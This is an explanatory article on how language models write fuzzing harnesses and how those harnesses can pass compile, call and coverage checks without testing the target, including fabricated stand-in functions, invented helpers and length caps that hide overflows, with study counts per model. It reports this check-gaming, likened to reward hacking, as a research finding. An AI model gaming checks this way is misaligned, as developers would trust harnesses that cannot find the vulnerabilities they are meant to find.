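# Coverage-gaming in AI-generated fuzzing harnesses

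## How fuzzing harnesses work and how language models write them

Fuzzing is a method of software testing in which a program called a fuzzer repeatedly runs other code on random or malformed input and checks for crashes. Developers use it mainly to find memory errors in C and C++, where a write past the end of a buffer can let an attacker take control of a machine. A fuzzer produces only strings of bytes, but most library functions need more specific inputs, such as a pointer to an initialised structure, an open file, or a length that matches a buffer. A fuzzing harness is a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls on the code under test. In much of the literature, it is called a fuzz target or a fuzz driver.

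People used to write most harnesses by hand. Since 2023, large language models have written them in bulk, and the systems that use these models mostly evaluate a harness by whether it compiles, raises code coverage (how much of the code runs during fuzzing) and produces crashes. A harness can do well on all three measures and still have almost no chance of finding a bug.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

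Most modern fuzzers use coverage to decide what to try next. The documentation for LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer that runs in the same process as the library it tests, describes how this works. The fuzzer keeps a corpus of sample inputs, which may start out empty. It picks an input, mutates it (changes a bit, inserts or erases a byte, splices two inputs together) and passes the result to the harness. Instructions that the compiler has inserted into the library record which parts of the code ran. If the mutated input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus for further mutation. Otherwise, the fuzzer normally discards it.

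A toy example in the same documentation makes the benefit concrete. A function crashes only if its input begins with the three characters "HI!". Blind guessing would hit those three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. In the sample log, libFuzzer's coverage counter climbs from 2 to 3 on run 144, to 4 on run 157, to 5 on run 1,345 and to 6 on run 1,696, and the crash follows not long after. Each step towards the right input uncovers a little new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and needs only one more lucky change to get to the next step. (libFuzzer also watches the values that the program compares and steers its mutations by them, which helps here too.)

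In this loop, the fuzzer uses coverage only to select which inputs to keep. But LLVM also recommends coverage to developers as an easy way to judge how good their harness is.

There are several kinds of coverage. Line coverage counts the lines of source code that ran. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions. If an `if` statement has no `else`, a test in which the condition is always true can cover every line but only one of the two branches. Edge coverage counts the jumps between basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no jump inside them. Fuzzers tend to use edges internally, and libFuzzer combines them with other signals, such as how often each edge ran, into "features".

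The coverage total also includes the code a harness runs to set up before it calls the function it is meant to test, the target function, and to clean up afterwards. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, therefore measured target-function coverage separately. For each input, they reset the counters on entry to the target function, read them again on exit, and took the difference.

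Coverage shows which code the fuzzer has reached. The fuzzer also needs a way to detect bugs in that code, because many memory errors cause no visible failure. A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer usually gets whatever byte is there and continues. A sanitizer is compiler instrumentation that stops the program when it detects such an error. AddressSanitizer catches accesses outside a buffer or to memory that the program has already freed, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches faults such as signed integer overflow, MemorySanitizer catches the use of uninitialised memory, and LeakSanitizer catches memory that the program never releases. When a sanitizer detects an error, libFuzzer saves the input that caused it to disk so that a developer can replay it. By default, libFuzzer also reports a failure if an input takes more than 1,200 seconds or pushes memory use past 2,048 megabytes.

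A sanitizer detects an illegal access but cannot determine whether the harness or the library caused it. Both run in one process, so a mistake in the harness can trigger the same error as a bug in the library, often with the same library function at the top of the crash report.

### One harness and its four jobs

libFuzzer asks for a single function with a fixed name, `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`, which receives a pointer to some bytes and their number. The harness below tests cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes JSON text. It is a cut-down version of the harness that the cJSON developers wrote, of which Debian's *cjson_read_fuzzer.c* is a copy.

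```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include "cJSON.h"

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    if (size < 2 || data[size - 1] != '\0') return 0;
    int formatted = data[0] & 1;

    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithOpts((const char *)data + 1, NULL, 1);
    if (json == NULL) return 0;

    char *text = formatted ? cJSON_Print(json)
                           : cJSON_PrintUnformatted(json);
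    free(text);
    cJSON_Delete(json);
    return 0;
}
```

*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four tasks for a harness: parsing the raw bytes into typed arguments, calling the library in a meaningful sequence, handling errors without crashing, and releasing every resource before returning.

The first two lines of the function body parse the input. The harness uses the first byte as an option (formatted or compact output) and treats the rest as JSON text. A C string ends at a zero byte, and the parser reads until it reaches one, so the harness rejects any input that lacks it. Without that check, the parser would read past the end of the fuzzer's buffer, and AddressSanitizer would report an overflow inside cJSON even though the bug was in the harness.

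The harness then calls the library to parse the text into a tree and print the tree back out, so the fuzzer exercises the printing code on whatever odd structures the parser has accepted. Parsing must come first because the printing code needs a tree.

Most random inputs are not valid JSON, and for these the parser returns a null pointer. This is normal behaviour, so the harness checks for it and returns without reporting an error. Many C libraries would crash if a caller passed that null pointer to the next function.

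Finally, the harness frees the printed text and the tree. The fuzzer calls this function thousands of times a second in one process, so even a small leak adds up, and LeakSanitizer or the memory limit will end the run. These repeated calls in one process also explain most of LLVM's other rules for harnesses. A harness must accept any input, including an empty one, must never call `exit()`, should do the same thing each time it gets the same bytes, and ideally should not modify global state.

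Even experienced people make mistakes in the last job, cleaning up. In the openvela project's copy of the original cJSON harness, the first four bytes of the input are option flags. One of them makes the harness copy the input and test the library's function for stripping whitespace. If the allocation for that copy fails, the harness returns without deleting the parsed tree, which leaks memory. The allocation will rarely fail in practice, so the leak is almost harmless, but the compiler doesn't warn about it and coverage figures wouldn't reveal it.

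*How Effective Are They?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides a harness slightly differently, into necessary parts (setup, the call and cleanup) and optional parts that improve it. The optional parts include calls to further library functions and explicit checks on results, which can catch wrong answers as well as crashes. The paper also describes two kinds of incorrect harness. One never passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library, so it can't find bugs, and the other initialises an argument wrongly, which can raise false crashes.

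### Entry points and bottom-up fuzzing

`cJSON_ParseWithOpts` is an entry point, a function through which outside input normally reaches the library. It can receive any string, so a crash on a properly terminated string is very likely a real bug. But when a harness starts at an entry point, random input must pass every check before it reaches deeper code, so that code may hardly ever run.

The alternative is bottom-up fuzzing, in which the harness calls an inner function directly. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with `crxDecodePlane`, a function in the camera-image decoding library LibRaw. The function receives an untyped pointer, treats it as the address of a complete `CrxImage` structure, and follows the pointers inside. In normal use, other LibRaw functions build that structure first. The example harness instead passes a buffer of up to 2,048 random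 bytes. The function crashes if the buffer is too small or if the bytes where a pointer should be are garbage.

If every real caller passes a well-formed structure, that crash is of no use to the LibRaw developers. It is a spurious crash, which comes from the harness or from a state that real use of the library cannot produce. Bottom-up fuzzing reaches code that a fuzzer would rarely reach from outside, but it skips the code that normally validates the input. A carefully written harness can partly make up for this by building the structure the way real callers do, but its author has to know how they do it.

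### OSS-Fuzz and OSS-Fuzz-Gen

The largest effort to have language models write harnesses grew out of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing important open-source software. According to Amusuo and colleagues, OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,300 projects and by May 2025 had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. It can only test the code its harnesses reach, and Amusuo and colleagues cite earlier research that traced most of the remaining gaps in coverage to the harnesses.

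Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (August 2023) reported a first experiment in using a language model to fill those gaps. The model drafted harnesses and repaired compilation errors, and people did the rest. One harness rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, a known vulnerability in the OpenSSL cryptography library. SecurityWeek reported that no harness had previously covered the code containing it. Google released the framework, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open source in January 2024.

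Google's release came with four metrics for a generated harness: whether it compiles, whether it crashes at run time, what coverage it reaches, and how its line coverage differs from that of the existing human-written harnesses. In a January 2024 experiment on more than 1,300 test cases from 297 projects, the framework produced valid harnesses for 160 projects, counting a harness as valid if it increased coverage at all. None of the four metrics directly measures whether the harness uses the library correctly.

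By November 2024, Google had reported added coverage in 272 projects, more than 370,000 newly covered lines, and 26 new vulnerabilities. The best known is CVE-2024-9143, an out-of-bounds memory access in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google judged that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. The team reported it on September 16, and the OpenSSL developers published a fix on October 16. Another vulnerability was in cJSON, in a function that a human-written harness already fuzzed. Any criticism of coverage as a measure has to account for these results, because harnesses that a system selected partly for coverage found real vulnerabilities that people had missed in heavily tested software.

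The coverage figures from the same work need more careful reading. The top result in Google's announcement was a project whose coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434, an increase of about 7,000%. These numbers match the oneDNN entry in the results table Google publishes with the code, which lists the project's total size as 210 lines. That total counts only the source code that the old harnesses had compiled in, and Google notes in a footnote that a new harness may bring in additional code, which can produce high percentages. Much of the 7,000% therefore reflects how little of oneDNN the old harnesses had included. For another project, usbguard, the table lists 20,979 lines covered by existing harnesses out of a total of 3,564, so the two columns can't refer to the same body of code.

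OSS-Fuzz-Gen has since become a system of several agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on the results. Amusuo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, published the first full description of it. The system looks for functions with little or no coverage and fuzzes them bottom-up in three stages. Agents write a harness, the fuzzer runs it, and other agents study the results and send suggestions back to the agents that wrote the harness.

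| Stage | Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Prototyper | Writes the first version of the harness | Compiler, code search |
| Writing | Enhancer | Revises the harness after feedback from the analysis stage | Compiler, code search |
| Analysis | Coverage analyzer | Reads coverage reports and suggests changes that would raise coverage | Code search |
| Analysis | Crash analyzer | Attributes each crash to the program or to the harness | Code search, debugger |

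The cycle stops when the system finds a bug it classifies as real, reaches its cycle limit, or stops increasing coverage. Amusuo and colleagues evaluated the system between July and September 2025, running ten separate trials for each of 1,555 functions, with up to five cycles per trial and five minutes of fuzzing per harness. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's strongest reasoning model. The system classified about 70% of the resulting crashes as false positives.

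By October 2025 the project's page listed 30 newly reported bugs found with the framework, most of them out-of-bounds reads, and in May 2026 Sheng and colleagues were still using it as a baseline for their own generator. By then language models had also become good at finding vulnerabilities by reading code, without a harness. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), published in late October, suggests that fuzzing still finds bugs that a model reading the code misses. Groß compared two tools that Google runs on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Over six months BigSleep, which is built on a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities, and Fuzzilli, a conventional fuzzer, found 37. Only 25% of the reported bugs overlapped, though dedicated experiments suggested a potential overlap closer to 60%. Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs and does not depend on model-written harnesses, so the comparison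 is not evidence for OSS-Fuzz-Gen in particular.

### The loop and its three checks

Other harness generators differ from OSS-Fuzz-Gen in detail but mostly share a four-step loop, which Yang and colleagues describe as generation, compilation, fixing and validation. The prompt names the target function and usually adds context, such as its definition, the header files it needs, or examples of code that calls it. The system compiles the harness that the model writes. If compilation fails, the system sends the error message back to the model and asks it to fix the harness. If compilation succeeds, the system validates the harness and sends any failure back to the model as well. The loop ends when the harness passes validation or the attempts run out.

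Context makes a large difference. On 85 functions from C projects in OSS-Fuzz, Yang and colleagues got acceptable harnesses for 50 when they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 little more than the function's declaration, and for 64 when they also gave it the headers and examples of use. The fixed order of steps also seems to help. Sherpa, a system that leaves the whole process to an agent, produced acceptable harnesses for only 9 of the same functions, partly because its agent kept reusing existing harnesses.

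Validation usually consists of three checks:

- The harness calls the target function.
- A short fuzzing run, typically 30 or 60 seconds, does not crash.
- Coverage rises during that run.

Sheng and colleagues write this as a set of conditions $C = \{C_{\text{call}}, C_{\text{fuzz}}, C_{\text{cov}}\}$. A generator accepts a harness $H$ when $H$ satisfies all of them.

Zhang and colleagues reject a harness if it crashes within a minute when started with no sample inputs. They assume that, because other people have already fuzzed these libraries heavily, the fault most likely lies in the harness. This is sensible, but a harness that finds a real shallow bug will also fail the check. To guard against that, they first fuzzed for ten CPU-days with the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses, collected the true bugs that turned up, and filtered those out by hand. After the first minute, a crash counts in the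 harness's favour, and the checks can't distinguish a bad harness that crashes late from a good one.

Because Zhang and colleagues did not trust the automatic checks on their own, they also wrote tests by hand for each of their 86 target functions. Some tests confirmed that the fuzzer's bytes ended up in the right place, such as a file's contents rather than its name. Others confirmed that the harness had made the necessary earlier calls or had started a server for the function to communicate with. For 29 of the 86 functions, judging a harness properly required this kind of knowledge of what the function is for. Writing tests by hand is feasible for 86 functions but not for the many thousands in OSS-Fuzz, so large systems use checks that work the same way for any function. Sheng and colleagues regard passing such checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A harness that fails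 to compile or never calls its target is useless, but passing these checks does not show that a harness is good.

### Coverage-gaming

Coverage-gaming here means passing the coverage and validity checks without testing the code for bugs. For example, a harness may contain a fabricated definition, which is a stand-in the model writes for one of the project's own functions. The fuzzer then spends its time on the stand-in instead of the real function. The term applies whether or not the model intended to game the checks. A model that cannot find the right initialisation function may write something plausible that compiles, much as it might invent a reference.

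The definition also excludes harnesses that test the library, but badly. For example, a harness that passes malformed structures to an inner function and crashes repeatedly wastes people's time for a different reason, and different checks catch it.

Coverage-gaming can become common only if something favours the harnesses that do it. A score can favour them in a prompt loop, in the choice among several attempts, or in training, and the effects differ somewhat between the three.

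In a prompt loop, the model does not change. It receives feedback, such as that the harness never calls the target function or that coverage stayed flat, and revises the harness until the reported problem goes away. The revision may remove only the symptom. Amusuo and colleagues examined 20 crashes by hand, and one arose in roughly this way. An agent had correctly worked out a rule for calling the function, but the coverage analyzer then suggested a change to raise coverage, and that change broke the rule. One case in 20 is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that coverage feedback can make a harness worse.

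Choosing among several attempts needs no feedback at all. Zhang and colleagues let a model try up to 40 times per function and counted the function as solved if one harness was good. With their best configuration, 37 of the 78 functions that they solved needed more than one try. Yang and colleagues allow three attempts on the same principle. Repetition is a reasonable way to use an unreliable writer, but it also multiplies the opportunities for a bad harness to slip through. Suppose that a model can't write a proper harness for some function, and that each independent attempt has a probability $f$ of passing the checks anyway. After $k$ attempts, the probability that the system has accepted at least one useless harness is

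$$1-(1-f)^k .$$

If $f$ is 5%, this comes to 14% for three attempts, 40% for ten and 87% for forty. These figures are only illustrative, and the problem affects Zhang and colleagues' own count less because their hand-written tests were meant to remove such harnesses. The problem is worst for the functions that are hardest for the model, because there are few or no good harnesses to choose over the bad ones. Keeping the attempt with the highest coverage also biases the choice towards harnesses that run a lot of code, whether or not that code belongs to the target function.

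Training on the score also changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high rewards. A trick that raised the reward on some functions during training would then carry over to functions the model has never seen. Adding a better check afterwards would reject the bad harnesses but would not remove the model's tendency to write them.

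Training models on coverage to write harnesses is still mostly a prospect. The generators described above prompt existing models and do not train them on coverage, although Google said in 2023 that it planned more fine-tuning for the task. Some systems that generate fuzzing inputs already use coverage as a training reward. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. RLF rewards a combination of coverage and vulnerabilities found, and CovRL-Fuzz gives extra reward for reaching rarely covered code and penalises invalid inputs. An input generator has less room to game the reward because it cannot change the harness and can raise coverage only by running more of the program. A model that writes the harness also determines which code the fuzzer runs and how, so it influences what the coverage figure measures.

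## Harnesses that pass the checks without running the target function

The crudest form of coverage-gaming takes only a few lines of C. The harness defines its own function under the target's name and calls that one. Suppose a hypothetical library contains a function called `parse_header`, and a model writes this harness for it:

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

static int parse_header(const uint8_t *p, size_t n)
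{
    if (n < 4) return -1;
    if (p[0] == 'P') return 1;
    return 0;
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    parse_header(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

This harness can pass all three of the usual checks. It calls a function named `parse_header`, but this is a stand-in defined in the harness file. It doesn't crash, because the stand-in reads only one byte and checks the length first. Coverage rises because builds for fuzzing normally instrument the harness along with the library. It increases when the fuzzer first tries an input of four bytes, and again when such an input starts with "P". The library's own `parse_header` never runs, so the fuzzer can't find bugs in it. The code still compiles because `static` keeps the stand-in private to the harness file, which avoids a conflict with the real function as long as the harness leaves out the header that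 declares it.

Other harnesses miss their target in less obvious ways. A model may call the real function but invent the helper that prepares its arguments, or it may submit one of the project's existing harnesses. It may also write a call that looks correct but never runs because an earlier step always fails.

### An invented helper in BIND 9

*HarnessAgent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the current version of a study of harness-generation pipelines, includes an example of an invented helper. The harness targets `dns_message_parse`, which decodes network messages in BIND 9, a widely used DNS server. The researchers generated it with their re-implementation of the method from *How Effective Are They?*.

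A correct harness has to create a memory context (the object through which BIND manages its allocations), create a message object, wrap the fuzzer's bytes in a buffer structure, and pass the message and the buffer to the target. The model's harness follows that outline. From top to bottom, it does the following:

| Part of the harness | What it does | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Include lines | Bring in BIND's declarations | |
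| `create_buffer_mock` | Allocates a buffer structure and stores the address of the fuzzer's bytes in a field called `data` | The model made up the function, and the structure has no such field |
| Variable declarations | Set up a result code, empty pointers for the message and memory context, and a variable called `buffer` | |
| `isc_mem_create` | Creates the memory context and returns early on failure | |
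| `dns_message_create` | Creates a message object for parsing | |
| Call to `create_buffer_mock` | Wraps the fuzzer's bytes | BIND's own function for this is `isc_buffer_init`; the line also declares `buffer` a second time, with a different type |
| `dns_message_parse` | Calls the real target | The buffer comes from the invented helper |
| `dns_message_destroy`, `isc_mem_destroy` | Clean up | Both are deprecated; the current functions end in `detach` |
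| Final return | Ends the run | Nothing has freed the invented buffer |

A comment in the harness openly labels the helper a mock, which is a programmer's word for a stand-in used in tests.

The harness did not compile. The compiler reported that the helper had no earlier declaration and that the code called two undeclared cleanup functions. (The helper's name in the compiler's messages differs slightly from its name in the listing, so Yang and colleagues may have edited the listing for print, which may also explain the double declaration.) The model could remove the message about the helper by adding `static`, whether or not the helper did anything sensible.

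This example shows how fabrication starts, but the harness calls the real target and never passed a validator. A helper like this can still ruin a harness that compiles. For example, if the helper left the buffer's recorded length at zero, `dns_message_parse` would receive an empty message on every run, and a check that the harness calls the function would still pass.

*Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors when a model writes a complex harness in one go. The model may call functions that don't exist or misuse macros, and the harness then often fails to compile.

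### How often models fabricate the target

Yang and colleagues counted the harnesses that passed validation with a fabricated definition of the target function. They used 85 of the 86 functions that Zhang and colleagues assembled in 2023, leaving out one project whose fuzzers did not build. Each of four models had three attempts per function. They considered a function solved if at least one harness passed both the three usual checks and the 2023 study's hand-written tests.

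They ran this with minimal context (little more than the target's declaration) and with richer context (which added headers and examples of use), then repeated each run without their new check for fabricated definitions. The last column below subtracts the fakes from the passes in the run without that check.

| Context | Model | Passed, check on | Passed, check off | Fakes, check off | Genuine, check off |
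|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 56 | 6 | 50 |
| Minimal | GPT-5-Mini | 49 | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| Minimal | DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| Minimal | Qwen3-Coder | 49 | 57 | 13 | 44 |
| Richer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Richer | GPT-5-Mini | 67 | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| Richer | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57 | 70 | 23 | 47 |
| Richer | Qwen3-Coder | 61 | 64 | 3 | 61 |

With the check on, the number of fakes is zero in every row, as it should be.

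The fakes were common enough to change the ranking of the models. DeepSeek produced the most fakes, but under minimal context and without the check, it ranked first of the four models, with 61 functions counted as solved. With the check, it ranked last, with 42.

The check also increased the number of genuine harnesses in five of the eight rows and left it unchanged in the other three. GPT-5-Mini went from 46 to 49 under minimal context and from 65 to 67 under richer context. DeepSeek went from 37 to 42 and from 47 to 57, and Qwen went from 44 to 49 under minimal context. Yang and colleagues attribute the increases to the check making the model continue until it produces a valid harness. Without the check, the system accepts a fake and stops. They report one count per setting and sampled the models at a temperature of 1, so the output varies from run to run. A difference of two or three functions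 could therefore be chance, but DeepSeek's gain of ten under richer context is less likely to be.

The hand-written tests apparently did not stop these fakes. Yang and colleagues list those tests among their criteria and describe removing only the fake check, so the 84 fakes in the table should have passed the tests. They could do so because a stand-in can receive the right bytes as well as the real function can.

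### What the syntax-tree check catches

The new check reads the harness's source code without running it. It uses Tree-sitter to parse the code into a syntax tree, in which every definition, call and expression is a node. The harness fails validation if the tree contains a function definition with the same name as the target.

This check would catch the `parse_header` stand-in. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the check would miss `create_buffer_mock`, because the helper's name differs from the target's. It would presumably also miss a macro that replaces the target's name before compilation, or a stand-in for a function that the target calls.

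The same limit applies to the table, because Yang and colleagues used this check to count the fakes as well as to reject them. Their figures leave out invented helpers, so the numbers of "genuine" harnesses are upper limits.

Running the harness gives more direct evidence than reading it. As part of their adversarial probing, Sheng and colleagues run a harness in a debugger with a breakpoint at the target function and record whether execution reaches it. However, a breakpoint set by name alone could stop at a stand-in function with the same name.

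### Calls that never happen

Yang and colleagues then tested their own generator, HarnessAgent, on a larger set of 243 functions, one from each of 65 C projects and 178 C++ projects. HarnessAgent gives the model tools for looking up definitions, headers and calling code while it works. With GPT-5-Mini and three attempts per function, it produced accepted harnesses for 87.69% of the C functions and 81.46% of the C++ functions. (These are the figures in the paper's table. The text gives 81.53% and 75.84%, but the table's percentages correspond to 57 and 145 functions, and the total of 202 matches the paper's own count of overlaps between methods.)

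They next fuzzed each harness for an hour and measured coverage of the target function. Of HarnessAgent's harnesses, 75.0% increased the target's coverage and 12.5% never reached the target. The rest either crashed or ran the target without increasing its coverage. The 2023 method did worse, with 18.4% never reaching the target. Yang and colleagues put the range at 10–21% for the existing methods as a group.

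Every method in this comparison already used the check for fabricated definitions, so these failures are in addition to the fakes it removed. The percentages most likely refer to the harnesses that passed validation, not to all 243 functions. If so, about 25 of HarnessAgent's 202 accepted harnesses never ran their target function, and about 150 increased that function's coverage. Those 150 cover about 62% of the 243 functions, while HarnessAgent had an accepted harness for 83%.

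A harness can pass a call check and then run for an hour without calling the target function. Yang and colleagues don't discuss individual cases, but one likely reason is that a call can appear in the source code without executing. The coverage check may not catch this, because coverage can rise in the setup code that comes before the call.

A harness for the image library j40, an example used by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, could easily pass the checks without running its target function, `j40_row`. This function works on decoded pixels, so a program must first load an image, choose an output format, advance to a frame, fetch that frame and get its pixels. A careful harness should return if any of these calls fails. If it sets up the first one wrongly, it will return every time before reaching `j40_row`, but it won't crash, and the fuzzer will still find new paths through the loading code.

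Zhang, Huang and colleagues also show the harnesses that existing generators wrote for j40. One, from a system called CKGFuzzer, loads the image, advances to a frame, and stops. Such a harness may well find bugs in the image loader, but it can't test `j40_row`.

Better prompts may help with this problem. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a prompt that gives the model the complete chain of calls leading to the target, along with the conditions each function in the chain requires.

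Sherpa looks for new harnesses by building the project with and without its agent's work and comparing the results. This exposed a problem with reused harnesses, because the comparison failed to register a new harness when the agent reused an existing one's name. Yang and colleagues don't say how often the agent had written new code under the old name and how often it had returned old work. A pipeline without this comparison could easily accept an old harness as a new one. A harness that the project's developers wrote will usually compile and run cleanly, and it will also pass the call check if it already calls the target.

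### Missing context or pressure from the loop

Yang and colleagues give two explanations for fabricated definitions. The first is that a model without enough context to find the right function makes one up. The second is that models exploit the validation checks, which the paper compares to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task). The experiment didn't train any of the models, so the pressure to exploit the checks could only have come from error messages and repeated attempts.

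The results under richer context support the first explanation, but unevenly. Across the four models, fakes fell from 53 to 31. Claude's fell to zero and Qwen's fell from 13 to 3, while DeepSeek's fell only from 24 to 23.

These totals also depend on how many functions a model solves properly. Extra context raises that number, which leaves fewer functions on which the model might fabricate a harness. To separate the two effects, the following figures cover only the functions for which a model had no genuine harness in the unchecked run, and show how many of them ended with a fake. They are calculated by subtraction from the table above.

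| Model | Minimal context | Richer context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 35 (17%) | 0 of 21 (0%) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 10 of 39 (26%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 of 48 (50%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13 of 41 (32%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |

Richer context seems to have made Claude and Qwen fabricate less often even on the functions they failed to solve. GPT-5-Mini produced fewer fakes because it failed less often, but when it did fail, it fabricated about as often as before. DeepSeek properly solved ten more functions, but a larger share of its remaining failures were fakes. The numbers are small, and the functions left unsolved with richer context are probably harder. Still, missing context can't fully explain DeepSeek's fabrication.

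The way these pipelines report errors gives some reason to suspect the loop as well. When a build can't find the code for a function that the harness calls, the linker reports an undefined reference. The cause is often the project's build script, which HarnessAgent avoids editing because the changes are complex and differ between projects. If replacing a different existing harness doesn't solve the problem, HarnessAgent sends the error to the model, which can only edit the harness. More documentation about the function wouldn't fix the build, but the model can make the error disappear by defining the missing function itself.

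In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues switched off only the check in HarnessAgent. The success rate fell by 12.31 percentage points for C and 17.98 for C++, or about 8 and 32 functions. Removing a filter should let more harnesses pass, so they must have subtracted the fakes afterwards, although they don't report doing this. If so, the system lost about 40 functions to fakes even though the model could look up source code at any time. The look-up tools returned something for about 94% of requests for headers, declarations and definitions, though some of those answers may have been wrong.

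These findings don't show how much each cause contributes, because every run included both a validation loop and some limit on context. Counting the fakes in the models' first drafts, before any error message, would help. If most fakes were already there, missing context would be a better explanation than the loop, and the reverse would be true if most appeared during repairs.

A developer would want both the context and the check. Context produced the larger gain in genuine harnesses (14 for Claude and 18 for GPT-5-Mini with the check on), but without the check, some fake harnesses still got through for three of the four models.

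### Which models the result covers

No one appears to have published a repeat of this count on models released in 2026. The result covers four models from 2025, two of which, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Mini, are smaller, cheaper alternatives to their makers' main models. Newer models may fabricate less because they find the right functions more often, or they may be better at writing stand-ins that get past a simple check, and the existing data can't show which.

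The nearest later evidence is *Janus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested a general coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 on a harder task. The agent had to write harnesses for 1,450 compiled C or C++ functions that the Java code in ten Android apps calls. It had no original source for them, only decompilers and an emulator. With no budget limit, it produced 45 harnesses that compiled and 13 that ran, all for simple functions with basic parameters.

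The agent invented field names, constructors and meanings for return values, and built later steps on them. It also treated a run without a crash as a success, which is a poor test. In an example from Zhang, Su and colleagues, a function immediately returns an error code unless the app has first called a separate initialisation function. A harness that skips the initialisation will run indefinitely without crashing and never reach the code that processes the data. The study doesn't count fabricated definitions that passed a validator, so its figures can't be compared with those of Yang and colleagues. It does suggest that a much stronger model than Haiku will still invent missing details when the real ones are hard to find.

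The older results also matter because researchers still use the older models. *FuzzAgent* (2026) compares its own system with OSS-Fuzz-Gen and several other harness generators using DeepSeek V3.2, the model that produced the most fakes in Yang and colleagues' count.

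## Coverage that rises without testing for vulnerabilities

A harness can run every line of the real target function and be unable to trigger a bug in it. Line and branch coverage record which code ran, but most memory errors also depend on the values the code used, such as the length of a copy or the address in a pointer.

### From running the code to detecting the bug

A fuzzer finds a bug only if four things happen in the same run:

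1. Execution reaches the faulty code.
2. The program is in a state that makes the code go wrong, for example with a length larger than the buffer.
3. That state causes a failure, such as a write outside the buffer or a wrong answer.
4. A detector, such as a sanitizer, notices the failure.

Each step requires the one before it. If $R$, $S$, $F$ and $D$ stand for the four events in order, the probability that a single input exposes the bug is

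$$P(D) = P(R)\cdot P(S \mid R)\cdot P(F \mid S)\cdot P(D \mid F).$$

Coverage gives information about $R$ and very little about the other three, because a faulty line counts as covered as soon as it runs. An unsigned division goes wrong only if the divisor is zero, so a fuzzer can run it millions of times without producing a wrong state. A function may compute a length that is one too large and return before using it, so the state is wrong but nothing fails. If a JSON printer drops a digit, the output is wrong, but no sanitizer will report it because the program made no invalid memory access.

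Some benchmarks record the first two steps separately. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Magma, a suite of open-source programs into which its developers reinserted 138 old bugs. Next to each bug is a "canary", a small piece of code that reports when a fuzzer reaches the bug and, separately, when the condition that triggers it is met. This is possible only because the developers already know where each bug is and what triggers it, information that isn't available to a harness generator working on new code.

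### A 64-byte buffer and a 32-byte cap

In a hypothetical example, a library function copies `len` bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking that they fit, and the harness never passes a `len` greater than 32.

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include <string.h>

/* In the library */
int read_tag(const uint8_t *src, size_t len)
{
    uint8_t buf[64];
    if (len == 0) return -1;
    memcpy(buf, src, len);        /* overflows if len > 64 */
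    if (buf[0] == '#') return 1;
    return 0;
}

/* In the harness */
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    size_t len = size;
    if (len > 32) len = 32;
    read_tag(data, len);
    return 0;
}
```

Three inputs are enough for full coverage:

| Input | `len` after the cap | What happens in `read_tag` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | The first check succeeds and the function returns −1 |
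| `#` | 1 | The function copies one byte, the second check succeeds, and it returns 1 |
| 100 letters `a` | 32 | The function copies 32 bytes, the second check fails, and it returns 0 |

Together, these inputs cover every line and both outcomes of every decision in the harness and the library. The faulty `memcpy` runs twice, but it overflows only when the length is at least 65. The harness never passes on that many bytes, so no input can cause the overflow. The third input would have caused it if the harness had passed on all 100 bytes.

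The usual validation checks favour the capped version. Without the cap, the fuzzer would probably overflow the buffer within a minute, and a pipeline that treats early crashes as harness bugs would send the harness back to the model for repair. Adding the cap is an easy way to remove the crash. Line and branch coverage stay at 100%, and the pipeline accepts the harness.

The cap is correct if the library's rules limit the length to 32 bytes, because a longer input would be API misuse. But if real callers can pass 100 bytes, the cap hides a vulnerability. The coverage report is identical in both cases, so someone has to check the cap against the library's documentation or its callers.

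A harness can also hide bugs by zeroing a structure that real callers leave uninitialised. MemorySanitizer then won't report an error when the library reads a field before setting it, even though the fuzzer may still cover all the code that reads the field.

### Coverage that adds little testing

The capped harness at least runs the code that contains the bug. Coverage can also rise in code that has little to do with the target or is unlikely to contain a vulnerability.

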